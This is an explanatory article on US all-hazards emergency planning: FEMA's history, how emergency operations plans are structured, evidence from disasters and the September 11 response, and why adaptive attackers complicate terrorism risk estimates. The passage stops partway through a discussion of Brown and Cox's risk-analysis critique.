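# All-hazards emergency management and planning for intelligent adversaries

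## The two planning models and how the dispute began

Emergency management is the work done before and after disasters to limit the harm they cause. The US Constitution leaves public safety mainly to the states. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), created in 1979, says in its training course that the federal duty is to help when an emergency is more than states, localities or individuals can handle. Since the 1990s, the declared method of FEMA and most other US emergency agencies has been all-hazards planning. They prepare one common set of plans, functions and people for every kind of disaster, with short additions for particular hazards. Critics accept that this suits floods and earthquakes but doubt that it works against attackers, who can study the preparations and plan around them.

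Practitioners divide emergency management into four phases. Mitigation reduces a community's exposure through long-term measures such as building codes and land-use rules. Preparedness builds the ability to act through plans, training, equipment and exercises. Response protects life and property when a disaster happens, and recovery is everything that follows, from providing temporary housing to reopening a road years later. In *The Red Pill*, an essay the Social Science Research Council published a few weeks after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the sociologist Kathleen Tierney argued that governments have to treat the four phases as a unit because what a community does in one changes the work in the others. For example, a town that has kept houses off its flood plain has fewer people to evacuate.

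Some newer lists have five verbs. The National Academies, writing about transport agencies, give prevent, protect against, mitigate, respond to and recover from. The added verb "prevent" makes most sense for events that people cause, since nobody can prevent an earthquake.

### A flood and a bombing

The floods that spread across nine Midwestern states in the summer of 1993 were a passive hazard, a source of harm that does not adapt to the defences against it. A higher levee at one town may push water on to the next, but an engineer can calculate that shift. Past floods are therefore a fair guide to future ones, as long as the climate and the land stay roughly the same.

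On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh set off a truck bomb outside the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. McVeigh was an intelligent adversary, meaning a person or group that intends harm, observes defences and chooses a target, method and time in response. Barriers that kept trucks away from the building might have saved the people in it, but they might also have led him to choose another building or weapon, and planners could not have predicted which from records of earlier bombings.

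Afterwards the two events looked more alike. In both, rescuers searched for people, doctors treated them, and officials sheltered those who had lost their homes, kept the public informed and cleared debris. Supporters of all-hazards planning start from that similarity, while critics start from the fact that McVeigh, unlike a river, could make choices beforehand.

### Civil defence and disaster relief in one agency

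All-hazards planning came out of an attempt to get more use from civil defence, the protection of civilians against enemy attack. In 1948 Russell Hopley, who ran civil-defence planning for the Secretary of Defense, proposed a peacetime organisation that would be useful in natural disasters even if war never came. The political scientist Patrick Roberts (2004), in *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*, finds that Hopley's report already contained the all-hazards idea, though not the name.

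The idea faded after the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the outbreak of the Korean War. In 1950 Congress passed separate laws for disaster relief and civil defence. From 1953 a single body, the Federal Civil Defense Administration, handled both, according to *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization* (Hogue and Bea, 2006), a history written for Congress's research service. But most of the money and nearly all of the public drills went to preparing for nuclear attack. Between January 1953 and June 1964 Washington coordinated aid for 180 major disasters, 87 of them floods. By Roberts's account, this work was small compared with the nuclear effort, on which the government spent nearly $600 million, in 1977 dollars, at its height in 1961.

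By the mid-1970s, responsibility for emergencies was split among several federal departments. President Richard Nixon had moved disaster relief to the housing department in 1973 and had put the General Services Administration, the government's property and supply agency, in charge of plans to keep the government running through an attack. Civil defence stayed in the Pentagon. In 1976 Congress allowed civil-defence organisations to help in natural disasters, provided this did not weaken their preparations for an attack.

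State officials had to deal with all of these offices. The National Governors' Association studied the arrangement in 1977 and found fragmentation in the states as well as in Washington. It recommended an approach it called comprehensive emergency management, which added mitigation and long-term recovery to preparedness and response, making four phases. On 28 February 1978 the governors formally asked for a single federal office. They also warned that federal and state officials had done little joint planning for the aftermath of terrorism. The Pentagon's civil-defence agency published the association's handbook from the project, *Comprehensive emergency management* (1979).

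On 19 June 1978, President Jimmy Carter sent Congress a plan to merge five agencies. In *Federal Emergency Management Agency Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan*, Carter (1978) argued that the warning, evacuation and communications systems for a nuclear attack should also be used for natural disasters and accidents. Most states and localities had already combined their emergency work on an "all hazard" basis, he wrote, and he saw no need for "a separate set of Federal skills and capabilities" for rare catastrophes. He expected the plan to save $10 million to $15 million a year. Civil defence was still tied to nuclear strategy, however, because Carter had the Secretary of Defense and the National Security Council oversee it.

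The plan for FEMA included terrorism from the start. At a House hearing, James McIntyre, Carter's budget director, said that a terrorist attack could have effects "quite similar" to those of a major natural disaster or accident. He stressed that FEMA would deal "only with the consequences of terrorism and not with the incident itself". Representative Elliott Levitas replied that this point concerned him most. The exchange, which Roberts reprints, already contains much of the later dispute, because the similarity McIntyre relied on applies only after an attack has happened.

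FEMA began on 1 April 1979 under President Carter's *Executive Order 12127* (1979), which gave it fire prevention, flood insurance and some duties for the emergency broadcast system. A second order in July added civil defence and disaster relief, the two functions the merger was meant to join.

### Towards nuclear attack, and back again

FEMA's first director, John Macy, began work on a single system for emergencies ranging from small local incidents to war. Louis Giuffrida, whom President Ronald Reagan appointed in 1981, had other interests. He had run a training centre in California that taught counterterrorism, and a colleague recalled that he pictured FEMA as a "junior CIA or FBI". In the same period the agency proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion civil defence programme. In August 1984 Attorney General William French Smith objected to a draft order, writing that it would turn FEMA into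 an "emergency czar". Giuffrida resigned the following year, after a federal investigation into alleged fraud and mismanagement.

How far FEMA favoured national security planning is open to argument. Haddow (2006) wrote in *The Challenges of Emergency Management Planning in 2005* that FEMA in the 1980s put its resources "almost exclusively" into nuclear attack and continuity of government. He was not a neutral witness, having been FEMA's deputy chief of staff in the 1990s under the leadership that reversed those priorities. The National Academy of Public Administration, which studied FEMA at Congress's request, found in 1993 that national security emergencies took about 38 per cent of the staff and 27 per cent of the budget, excluding the disaster relief fund. Those shares are far below "almost exclusively", though they may have been higher before the Cold War ended.

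Hurricanes Hugo and Andrew discredited FEMA more than any budget figure did. After Hugo in 1989, Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina called the agency's staff "a bunch of bureaucratic jackasses", although congressional auditors later concluded that FEMA had generally met its legal obligations. Andrew reached south Florida on 24 August 1992, four months after FEMA had completed a Federal Response Plan that gave roles to 27 agencies and the Red Cross. The storm put the local police, fire and emergency services out of action, leaving the county no way to tell the state what it needed. Three days later Kate Hale, the county's emergency director, asked at a press conference, "Where the hell is the cavalry on this one?" President George H. W. Bush sent nearly 20,000 troops and bypassed FEMA by putting his transportation secretary in charge.

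The Academy blamed FEMA's national security side in particular. It charged that the National Preparedness Directorate had withheld communications and transport equipment from disaster work for fear of exposing it to an enemy. William Cumming, a lawyer at FEMA from its founding until 1999, disputed this. He told Roberts that the agency had released such equipment since 1984 and that its real problem was having too little staff and money for both jobs. One document favours the Academy's account. In July 1992, a month before Andrew, FEMA's general counsel advised that the Civil Defense Act gave no authority for a federal response to a natural catastrophe.

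James Lee Witt, who became FEMA's director under President Bill Clinton in 1993, made all hazards the agency's declared mission. He abolished the directorate, reorganised FEMA around the phases of emergency management, and sent communications vehicles from the national security programmes to the Midwest floods. Congress supported the change. In 1993 it removed the rule that using civil-defence money for disasters must not detract from preparing for attack, and in October 1994 it repealed the Civil Defense Act. About $196 million in civil-defence and related funds moved to natural-disaster and all-hazards programmes. FEMA's *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996) gave the agency's goal as a national system that was "comprehensive, risk-based, and all-hazard in approach".

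In practice, FEMA emphasized natural hazards. Roberts thinks this was easy to foresee because storms and floods follow fairly predictable courses and require skills, such as evacuation and damage assessment, that carry over from one disaster to the next, while terrorism is rare and technical. A longtime FEMA employee was more critical, saying that Witt had "reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others". FEMA also declined an offer to train local responders for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. One former civil-defence official said that he asked Witt twice and that Witt refused, but Witt says that he asked the attorney general to transfer the training office to FEMA and that she refused.

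FEMA's mandate was vague enough to let it lean towards preparing for attack in one decade and away from it in the next. That makes its record hard to use as evidence. If FEMA was poorly prepared for terrorism in 2001, all-hazards planning could be defective, or the agency's leaders could have spent the money on something else. A Defense Department official had seen the difficulty in May 1993, when he wrote to FEMA that the relevant question was which preparations the government would commit itself to and who would pay for them, rather than whether "all hazards" includes "attacks".

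### Two claims to test

The dispute rests on two claims. The first is that disasters have similar enough consequences for common preparation to work. *Reassessing the Effectiveness of All-Hazards Planning in Emergency Management* (Gregory 2015), an article in a student journal, quotes FEMA's planners, who wrote in 2010 that the causes of emergencies vary greatly but "many of the effects do not". The second claim is that adversaries defeat such preparation by adapting to it. Gregory draws on Zhuang and Bier (2007), who argued that protecting a target from attackers is a different kind of problem from guarding against a storm or an earthquake, because attackers "can adapt their strategies" once they see what the defender has paid for.

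Zhuang and Bier's statement is narrower than the claim it supports, because they were writing about protection before an event. Gregory grants that response and recovery may need similar resources whatever the cause, and he places the difference in mitigation. Both observations could therefore be correct, and a finding about protective measures such as barriers and guards would not settle whether the need for response resources such as ambulances depends on the cause.

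The case for common preparation is weaker if attacks regularly require skills or organisation that no natural disaster requires. Hardly anyone denies that attackers adapt, so defenders of the objection from adaptation have to show that adaptation undermines the shared functions themselves, for instance because an attacker targets the rescuers or chooses a form of harm that the common plan doesn't cover.

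### Timeline, 1979 to 2026

Hogue and Bea supply most of the organisational dates up to 2005.

- **1 April 1979:** FEMA begins work; civil defence and disaster relief join it in July.
- **1981–1985:** Louis Giuffrida directs FEMA and favours civil defence and counterterrorism.
- **1989:** Hurricane Hugo brings heavy criticism of FEMA's response.
- **August 1992:** Hurricane Andrew overwhelms local responders in south Florida.
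- **1993–1994:** James Lee Witt reorganises FEMA around all hazards; Congress repeals the Civil Defense Act.
- **19 April 1995:** Timothy McVeigh bombs the federal building in Oklahoma City.
- **11 September 2001:** Al-Qaeda hijackers attack New York and the Pentagon.
- **1 March 2003:** FEMA becomes part of the new Department of Homeland Security.
- **29 August 2005:** Hurricane Katrina strikes the Gulf Coast.
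- **June 2026:** In the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), the Trump administration declares that the all-hazards approach to risk "has reached the limit of its utility".

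## How all-hazards planning works

American towns, counties and states describe their all-hazards preparations in an emergency operations plan. The federal guidance on writing one is FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), which planners usually call Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101. FEMA does not require a particular format, though some states do. The most common format has a base plan, followed by annexes for functions such as evacuation and then annexes for particular hazards.

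Some local governments organise the plan by department instead, so that a fire chief can read the fire department's chapter and skip the rest. FEMA suggests that planners check whether people in the emergency operations centre, the room from which officials coordinate a response, work by function or by department. The plan should be organised the same way, because it is meant to describe what people would do.

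### The base plan and its annexes

The base plan is mostly administrative. Planners use it to describe the hazards the community faces, state their assumptions, assign duties to each organisation, and explain how those organisations will share information and pay for the response. They also list the laws that give officials emergency powers.

FEMA's reason for having one base plan is that different hazards create the same tasks. A flood, a wildfire and a hazardous material leak can each lead a town to order an evacuation and open shelters. The flood may take days to arrive and the leak only minutes, but in FEMA's view the general tasks of moving and housing people do not change.

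The functional annexes contain the plan's details. FEMA provides checklists for 23 functions, some as specialised as sorting donated goods. A local plan should cover at least warning, public information, evacuation, shelter, security, emergency medical care and communications among responders.

Planners decide how to warn people, whether by mobile-phone alert, broadcast, siren or a knock on the door, and they draft the messages in advance. For evacuation, they have to establish who can order people to leave, when it is safer to stay indoors, and how people without cars will travel. They also need a policy for residents who refuse to go. FEMA's examples include forcibly removing them, contacting their next of kin, marking their houses and doing nothing.

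The medical annex covers sorting casualties by urgency, tracking each patient from the scene to the hospital, and making more room in the mortuary. In the shelter annex, planners arrange staff and food, decide how to check new arrivals for contamination, and find space for pets, since some owners will not evacuate without them. They also prepare for incompatible radios, overloaded phone networks and the loss of the emergency call centre, with amateur radio operators as one fallback.

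Planners use the hazard annexes only for procedures that differ from the ones they have already described. FEMA gives the example of mutual aid, the agreements under which neighbouring places lend each other staff and equipment. The mutual-aid annex describes how to ask for help, and the pandemic annex must add that the neighbours may have none to spare because the disease will have reached them too.

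FEMA does not want anyone to follow the finished plan exactly. It advises planners to test the same plan in exercises covering events of different kinds and sizes. It also advises them to write down what would trigger any exceptional measure an event might require, such as a waiver of transport rules.

### The Federal Response Plan

The federal government applied this structure nationally in April 1992, when it issued the Federal Response Plan. According to a U.S. Coast Guard instruction, the plan grouped by function the kinds of federal help a state was most likely to need. The twelve groups were called emergency support functions, and each had a lead agency that coordinated the work.

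The second edition, FEMA's *Federal Response Plan* (1999), kept the twelve functions: transportation, communications, public works, firefighting, information and planning, mass care, resource support, health and medical services, urban search and rescue, hazardous materials, food, and energy. The list has no function for floods or earthquakes. The plan covered any fire, flood or explosion "regardless of cause" if the president declared a major disaster or emergency. The federal list has since grown to fifteen functions, and many states have added one for the National Guard.

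The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) likens FEMA to a "concierge" for the government's resources. If a county runs short of generators, for example, it asks its state, which can ask FEMA to find a federal agency that has some.

The plan was never entirely generic. FEMA could use it alongside separate federal plans for oil and chemical spills and for radiological emergencies. The 1999 edition also had an annex for one specific type of incident, terrorism.

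The poor response to Hurricane Andrew, a few months after the plan came out, shows that a government can list the right functions, put an agency in charge of each, and still respond badly. It is not evidence about adversaries.

### Quarantelli's argument for generic plans

Much of the case for this design came from sociology. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in 1963, argued that what a community must do after a disaster depends more on the disaster's effects than on its cause. He concluded that a community should write one generic plan and make specific additions where it needs them.

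Quarantelli started from the demands that a disaster makes on a community. Some come directly from the disaster agent, his term for the flood, fire or chemical that does the damage, and include the need for warning, rescue and medical care. Others come from the response, because agencies have to contact one another, find out what has happened, allocate staff and equipment, and agree on who decides what. He and his colleagues held that many of the problems in a disaster arise from the community's own efforts to deal with it. If so, a plan that covered only what is peculiar to floods would miss many of the problems that arise during one.

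The two sorts of demand are hard to separate in practice. After a chemical leak, a commander cannot send ambulance crews forward until someone has measured the gas, so the chemical affects the coordination as well as the injuries. The functions also look most alike when planners describe them in general terms. "Evacuate the area" fits both a flood and a gas cloud, but a two-day evacuation needs different vehicles, messages and routes from a twenty-minute one.

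Quarantelli's second premise was that people and organisations behave in much the same way whatever causes a disaster. He based it on field research that had found no significant differences in behaviour between natural and technological disasters. An adversary bears most directly on this premise, because the research compared natural disasters with accidents and did not show that behaviour is the same in attacks. Quarantelli also noted that most of the studies came from developed countries, and he thought that catastrophes differed in kind from ordinary disasters and needed somewhat different planning.

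*Terrorism Disasters and Security*, a 2003 editorial, classes terrorism separately from natural hazards, technological hazards and social hazards such as riots because of the malevolence behind it. The editorial's examples of hospital collapses show that blame alone does not distinguish terrorism from other hazards. Hospitals collapsed in earthquakes in El Salvador in 2001 and at Bam, Iran, in 2003 because they were poorly built, although the risk was familiar and engineers knew how to build against it. People were culpable for those deaths too, but no one had chosen the hospitals as targets.

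All-hazards planning also rested on the practical premise that one plan costs less than several. A community with separate plans for each hazard, often written by different organisations, pays repeatedly for the same work and may end up with plans that conflict. That is a good reason to share the common parts, but sharing them does not fund the specialised parts, and a thin annex for a rare event can make a plan look more complete than it is. FEMA itself makes exceptions for communities near chemical-weapons stockpiles and nuclear power plants, which can belong to special programmes that publish their own planning requirements.

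Quarantelli's argument is therefore most convincing about organisation. Every large emergency requires agencies to communicate and divide up the work, and a community can practise both without knowing which kind of emergency it will face. The argument is weaker for equipment and technical skill, and his evidence does not show whether an attack changes how people and agencies behave.

### A chlorine release, with and without an attacker

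To judge the overlap, suppose a freight train derails at night on the edge of a town and the crash tears open a tank car of chlorine. Railways carry chlorine as a liquid under pressure. When it escapes, it turns into a gas that is heavier than air, drifts with the wind, collects in low ground and damages the lungs.

A caller reports the crash, and the dispatcher alerts the fire service and the neighbouring county, which the cloud may reach. A hazardous-materials team measures the gas and estimates where it is heading. The incident commander, the person in charge at the scene, must then choose between evacuating people and telling them to stay indoors with the windows shut. Evacuation may take people through the cloud, while staying indoors works only if the gas passes before too much of it gets inside.

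Officials add the street names to the warning they drafted beforehand and send it out. Ambulance crews and hospitals decontaminate patients, and shelter staff check new arrivals for contamination. Meanwhile, specialists try to close the leak, and public works staff plan the clean-up.

Suppose that someone released the chlorine on purpose. The gas and the injuries are the same as in an accident, and for the first hour the responders may not know that it was an attack. This is one of the best arguments for a common plan, because crews can start warning and treating people before anyone has established the cause. But an attacker may also have left a bomb for the crews, so they need to look for one before they have any proof of an attack.

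| Task | After an accident | After an attack | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the gas and predict its path | The hazardous-materials team samples the air and checks the wind | The team does the same work | Same |
| Warn residents | Officials use phone alerts, broadcasts and sirens | Officials use the same channels | Same |
| Treat the injured | Crews decontaminate patients, help them breathe and take them to hospital | Patients need the same care | Same |
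| Move and shelter people | Officials pick safe routes and buildings away from the cloud | Police also check the routes and buildings for further danger | Changed |
| Close the leak and clean up | Specialists start as soon as the air allows | They also check for explosives and try to preserve evidence | Changed |
| Inform the public | Officials explain where the gas is and what to do | They also face questions about the attacker and may withhold details for the investigation | Changed |
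| Keep order | Police close roads and guard empty homes | Police also guard responders and hospitals | Changed |
| Identify and catch the attacker | Does not arise | Detectives collect evidence and look for suspects | New |
| Prevent a second attack | Does not arise | Police search for other devices and alert other likely targets | New |
| Protect people from reprisals | Does not arise | Police protect groups whom others may blame | New |

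"Terrorism is a motivation rather than a mode of attack," FEMA's planners write, and they similarly consider the fire, medical and public-information work after a terrorist attack essentially the same as after an accidental spill. They list investigation, attribution and protection from secondary events among the exceptions. Their guide also asks communities to plan for protecting racial, ethnic and religious groups during a terrorism alert.

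The table supports FEMA's position on life-saving work, most of which carries over to attacks. Nearly all the changed and new tasks concern security, and they fall to some of the same people at the same time. For example, a police officer searching a shelter for explosives cannot also direct traffic out of town. An attack also makes it harder to settle who is in charge, since the police and the fire service may want to use the same site for different purposes.

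A list of tasks also leaves out scale. A derailment happens wherever a rail or wheel fails, but an attacker can choose a place and time at which the town will struggle to cope. Even if the medical annex describes the right treatment, there could then be far more patients than the hospitals can take.

### Evidence from riots and from New York

Quarantelli doubted that every crisis with casualties and damage belonged in one category. In 1993 he compared how individuals, organisations and communities behaved before, during and after disasters and riots. He treated riots as a separate kind of crisis because disasters tend to bring a community together, while a riot is itself a conflict.

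The sociologists Lori Peek and Jeannette Sutton extended his comparison to terrorism in *An Exploratory Comparison of Disasters, Riots and Terrorist Acts* (2003), with the attacks of 11 September 2001 as their main example. They found that terrorist attacks resembled both disasters and riots. Volunteers and donations poured into New York, as they do after an earthquake, but the site was also a crime scene, and some Americans turned on innocent Muslim neighbours. The comparison supports generic planning for rescue and the care of survivors, and suggests that planners should also expect social conflict. It relies heavily on one exceptional attack and compares behaviour, not plans, so it cannot show whether a generic plan would have worked better than a special one.

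Researchers have studied New York's response to the September 11 attacks more closely than almost any other. The city's emergency operations centre was in 7 World Trade Center, near the twin towers. Staff had to leave after the attack, and the building collapsed late that afternoon. The attack went beyond the city's worst-case plans, but according to the Social Science Research Council's *Strength of a City*, the response and its management continued without interruption through the most intense phase. The Center for Technology in Government credits Larry Knafo, who had helped to create the city's emergency management office, with leading the work to set up a substitute centre on Pier 92 within 72 hours.

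James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, of the Disaster Research Center, went to New York soon after the attack and observed the work at the pier. They concluded that the city had lost a building but kept the organisation that worked in it. Officials already knew one another and kept their roles at the new site. They could also draw on people, equipment and space from the rest of the city, its neighbours, the state and the federal government. In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf describe planning as the "backbone" of a response and creativity as the way to adapt when circumstances change.

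Kendra and Wachtendorf also studied the evacuation by boat. Hundreds of thousands of people left Lower Manhattan that day on ferries, tugs and other vessels. Nobody had planned an evacuation of that kind. Some crews set out on their own initiative, and the Coast Guard then called for all available boats and helped to organise them. The researchers found from interviews and participants' accounts that the mariners had relied on their knowledge of the harbour, their boats and one another.

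The operations centre supports the case for all-hazards planning, because the working relationships and assigned roles it depended on were not specific to terrorism. The boats show that capable people can carry out a familiar function in an unfamiliar way, but they are weaker evidence for all-hazards planning because those people were not following an emergency plan.

Small Wars Journal's *Responding to Urban Disasters, Post Two (Post 6 of 14)* is less flattering, arguing that the city had no overall manager to settle tensions between organisations as the work went on. The police and fire departments had competed for money for years, and their rivalry affected how well they worked together. Mayor Rudy Giuliani had also moved the operations centre next to the World Trade Center despite resistance from advisers, who preferred a secure site across the Brooklyn Bridge. Terrorists had bombed the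 World Trade Center in 1993, so anyone thinking about an adversary could have seen the danger, though a planner thinking only about storms might have missed it.

The towers stood long enough for firefighters to gather in and around them, and the collapse then killed 343 members of the Fire Department. A fast response would be a strength in most disasters, but in this one it also put more rescuers in danger. This was true whether or not the hijackers expected the buildings to fall.

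Kendra and Wachtendorf call their work in *Creativity in Emergency Response After the World Trade Center Attack* an "exploratory case study", and what it can prove is limited. Researchers had no similar city with a different kind of plan to compare with New York, so they cannot separate the effect of planning from that of the city's wealth, its large emergency services or its busy harbour. A smaller place that lost its operations centre might have had nothing to replace it with. The hijackers also died in the crashes, so New York had to deal with the consequences of an attack but not with an attacker who was watching the rescue and adapting to it.

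### Where the model stops

Defenders of all-hazards planning generally concede that it deals with consequences and does little to stop the next attack. FEMA said the purpose of the Federal Response Plan was to address "the consequences of any major disaster or emergency", and applied the plan to terrorism on the same terms. In its later guide, FEMA describes emergency operations plans as generally concerned with response and expects them to fit alongside other plans for prevention and protection. FEMA's catalogue of advice, *Planning Guides*, includes a separate guide on how operations centres should exchange information with fusion centres, the state and local offices that pool intelligence about threats.

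Under the 2021 guide, little of this work falls to the emergency planner. The three items on its law-enforcement checklist are providing security for an incident, deciding how much is needed, and keeping in touch with supporting agencies. None involves finding an attacker. FEMA tells planners to put any measures for preventing terrorism in the terrorism annex, but refers them to their states for specific guidance. It also asks them to summarize where and how floods, earthquakes, tornadoes and winter storms are likely to strike, and for floods they can start from a map of the flood plain. The guide's entry on terrorism doesn't ask for a similar summary.

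## Why an adapting attacker upsets the risk estimates used for natural hazards

Flood-plain maps are based on estimates of how often water will reach each street. Emergency planners have no such map for terrorism. One would be hard to draw because attacks are rare, and even with more data, an attacker could read the map and choose a street that looked safe.

### How engineers estimate the risk of a flood

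Engineers use records of the river's flow to estimate the annual exceedance probability, the chance that the flow will pass a given level in any one year. The "hundred-year flood" has a 1 per cent chance. If it would do $50 million of damage to a town, the expected loss from it is 1 per cent of that, or $500,000 a year. The town can compare this figure with the yearly cost of a levee.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) sets out the calculation in more detail. Analysts estimate how often the river will carry a given volume of water, how high the water will then stand, whether the levee will hold, and how much damage a flood would do. Some of the uncertainty comes from year-to-year variation in the river's flow, and the rest comes from gaps in what analysts know, for instance about the soil under the levee.

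Those gaps can be large. Most rivers have 50 to 100 years of records, too few for a good estimate of a thousand-year flood, so geologists look for traces that older floods left in the landscape. Even a mature assessment may be uncertain by a factor of three to ten. During Hurricane Katrina, water flowed over some of New Orleans's levees, but others collapsed before the water reached the height they were designed to withstand, because the soil was weaker than expected.

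The National Research Council nevertheless judged the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be "near the state of the art" and good enough for near-term decisions. Analysts had extensive data, could compare predictions with what happened, and knew where the models were weak. For longer-term decisions, the committee wanted the models to take more account of climate change, social disruption and failures that spread from one service to another. It also noted that a levee can encourage people to build behind it, so a later flood does more damage. A defence can therefore change the risk from a passive hazard too, but it does so by changing the behaviour of residents, who do not intend the damage.

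### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Department of Homeland Security used the same kind of calculation for terrorism, with this formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the likelihood of an attack, vulnerability is the likelihood that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. For a flood, the three terms are the chance of high water, the chance that the levee fails, and the damage to the town. The National Research Council traces the method to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames.

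An analyst can safely estimate the three numbers separately and multiply them only if they are independent, meaning that none of them varies with the others. Suppose that a chemical plant's alarm is out of order half the time, and that a raid on the plant succeeds only when the alarm is off. If the chance of a raid is 0.1 a year, the formula gives a 0.05 chance of a successful one. But if the raiders can tell when the alarm is off, they will come only then and always succeed, so the true chance is 0.1, twice the estimate. The same calculation would be right for lightning and a faulty fire alarm, because lightning strikes whether or not the alarm is working.

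The analyst could correct the figure by estimating how likely a raid is to succeed given that the raiders chose when to attack. The National Research Council accepts that analysts can, in principle, estimate such conditional probabilities and multiply them. It is harder to account for how the raiders respond to defences. Once the plant repairs its alarm, they may go to another plant or find a way in that the alarm does not cover, so the analyst needs new estimates for every defence under consideration. The committee kept threat, vulnerability and consequence as categories for organising information, but it rejected simply multiplying the three to calculate terrorism risk.

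### When an attacker switches or gives up

A small example shows how much the feedback can matter. Suppose a town has two important sites. Destroying site A would cause a loss of 100 and destroying site B a loss of 80, in whatever unit the town uses. The chance of a destructive event is 0.2 a year. The town can afford one barrier, which would cut the loss at A from 100 to 25.

If the danger is a storm that can hit only A, the barrier cuts the expected annual loss from 20 (0.2 × 100) to 5 (0.2 × 25), a saving of 15.

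Now suppose the danger is an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. Without the barrier, he would attack A, so the expected loss again starts at 20. With the barrier, he can do more damage at B, and the expected loss is 16 (0.2 × 80). The barrier still protects A, but it reduces the expected loss by only 4. This is target substitution, in which an attacker switches to another target or method after the defender protects the first.

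A different attacker might attack only if he could destroy something worth at least 90. The barrier deters him by leaving no such target, so the expected loss falls to zero, a reduction of 20.

| Source of harm | Response to the barrier at A | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm that can hit only A | None | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Attacker who switches | Attacks B instead | 20 | 16 | 4 |
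| Attacker who gives up | Makes no attack | 20 | 0 | 20 |

An analyst who left the chance of an attack on A at 0.2 would value the barrier at 15 in every case. That is nearly four times its value against the attacker who switches and a quarter less than its value against the one who gives up. The National Research Council warned of both errors in the department's work. The errors do not reliably cancel out. If the two kinds of attacker were equally likely, the barrier would save 12 on average, and 15 would be right only if the chance of facing the one who gives up were about 69 per cent.

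The example also supports an objection by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, who argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that analysts cannot add up the risks they calculate with the formula, or use the scores to find the best way of dividing a budget among defences. A barrier at B alone would save nothing, since the attacker was going to A anyway, and a barrier at A alone saves 4. But if a second barrier would also cut the loss at B to 25, the two together would save 15. Analysts could not discover this by scoring the sites one at a time. Cox preferred models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing among them.

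Attackers can respond only to defences they know about. Had the town kept its barrier secret, both attackers would have gone to A and the saving would have been 15 each time. Publicity lowers the saving by 11 if the attacker switches targets and raises it by 5 if he gives up. Zhuang and Bier (2007) found in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* that defenders should generally advertise their defences, but the attacker in their model knows enough to deduce a defence that is kept secret.

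Biological weapons offer more realistic cases. *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review of bioterrorism estimates, points out that terrorists might respond to a stockpile of antibiotics by developing a strain of anthrax that resists them.

The reviewers thought that smallpox vaccine probably had the opposite effect. The United States had stockpiled it publicly, and it can still help when given up to seven days after exposure. A rational terrorist would therefore be unlikely to choose smallpox over an equally difficult weapon that could do more harm. This is deterrence from using smallpox, but it is also substitution if the terrorist uses the other weapon instead.

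### Two reviews of the government's estimates

The bioterrorism estimates came from the department's 2006 Biological Threat Risk Assessment, which compared the risks of terrorists using each of 28 pathogens. A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment in 2008 and advised the department to correct its deficiencies before basing decisions on it. According to the National Academies, a central question in the review was how to model intelligent adversaries "by other than probabilistic estimates." The committee also complained that officials who briefed it had used technical terms ambiguously and sometimes wrongly.

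The 2010 review covered the whole department, and its committee examined six models and processes, including those for protecting infrastructure and the scores used to allocate grants. Except for the work on natural disasters, the National Research Council found no method yet adequate to support the department's decisions, because no one had shown that the methods were valid and reliable. It was also unclear whether the department was on course to develop better ones.

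Officials told the committee that they were acting on most of the 2008 recommendations on bioterrorism, but the committee called their response incremental. The bioterrorism model still needed far more expert estimates than anyone's limited knowledge of the subject could support, and it was too complex for outsiders to check. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey was satisfied with another of the models, which it had begun developing before the department existed, but the committee was concerned that this model was also needlessly complex and lacked validation. A user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a model works, because the user cannot tell whether the estimate was good if no attack comes.

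Estimates of threat were the weakest part. Intelligence reports seldom identify the attacker, target, technique and timing of a plot, so analysts must piece fragments together. The department also asked outside specialists for their judgement, but it often had to take whoever was available. Vulnerability was easier to estimate, although knowing whether a building would withstand an attack does not show which building an attacker will choose. According to the National Research Council, engineers understand how to calculate the effect of a blast on a building, much as they do the effect of wind or water.

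Some of these faults had little to do with adversaries. The committee recommended that the department document its models, test them and submit them to outside experts, steps that a flood model would also need. But better documentation would not fix the threat estimates if analysts kept treating the attacker's choice as a fixed probability. The committee also recommended that the department explore alternatives, including game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

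### The case for keeping probabilities

Some specialists saw no need for a different method for adversaries. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Barry Ezell and four colleagues (2010) argued that analysts could keep using probabilities if they did so carefully. They wrote that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, whether the event is an attack or an earthquake. They considered expected losses a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. According to the National Research Council, other experts took a similar view. The council cited an analysis whose attack scenario was narrow enough for a probability to be reasonable.

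Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker may use the estimate itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too difficult, so he chooses the third. The attacks the experts thought most likely then have no chance of happening, however skilled the experts were.

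Secrecy would prevent that, but Brown and Cox's other main example works even if the attacker never sees the estimates. He can choose attack A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one attack, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or spread the same budget over both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Conventional analysis favours concentrating on B, since an attacker who wants to succeed should choose it.

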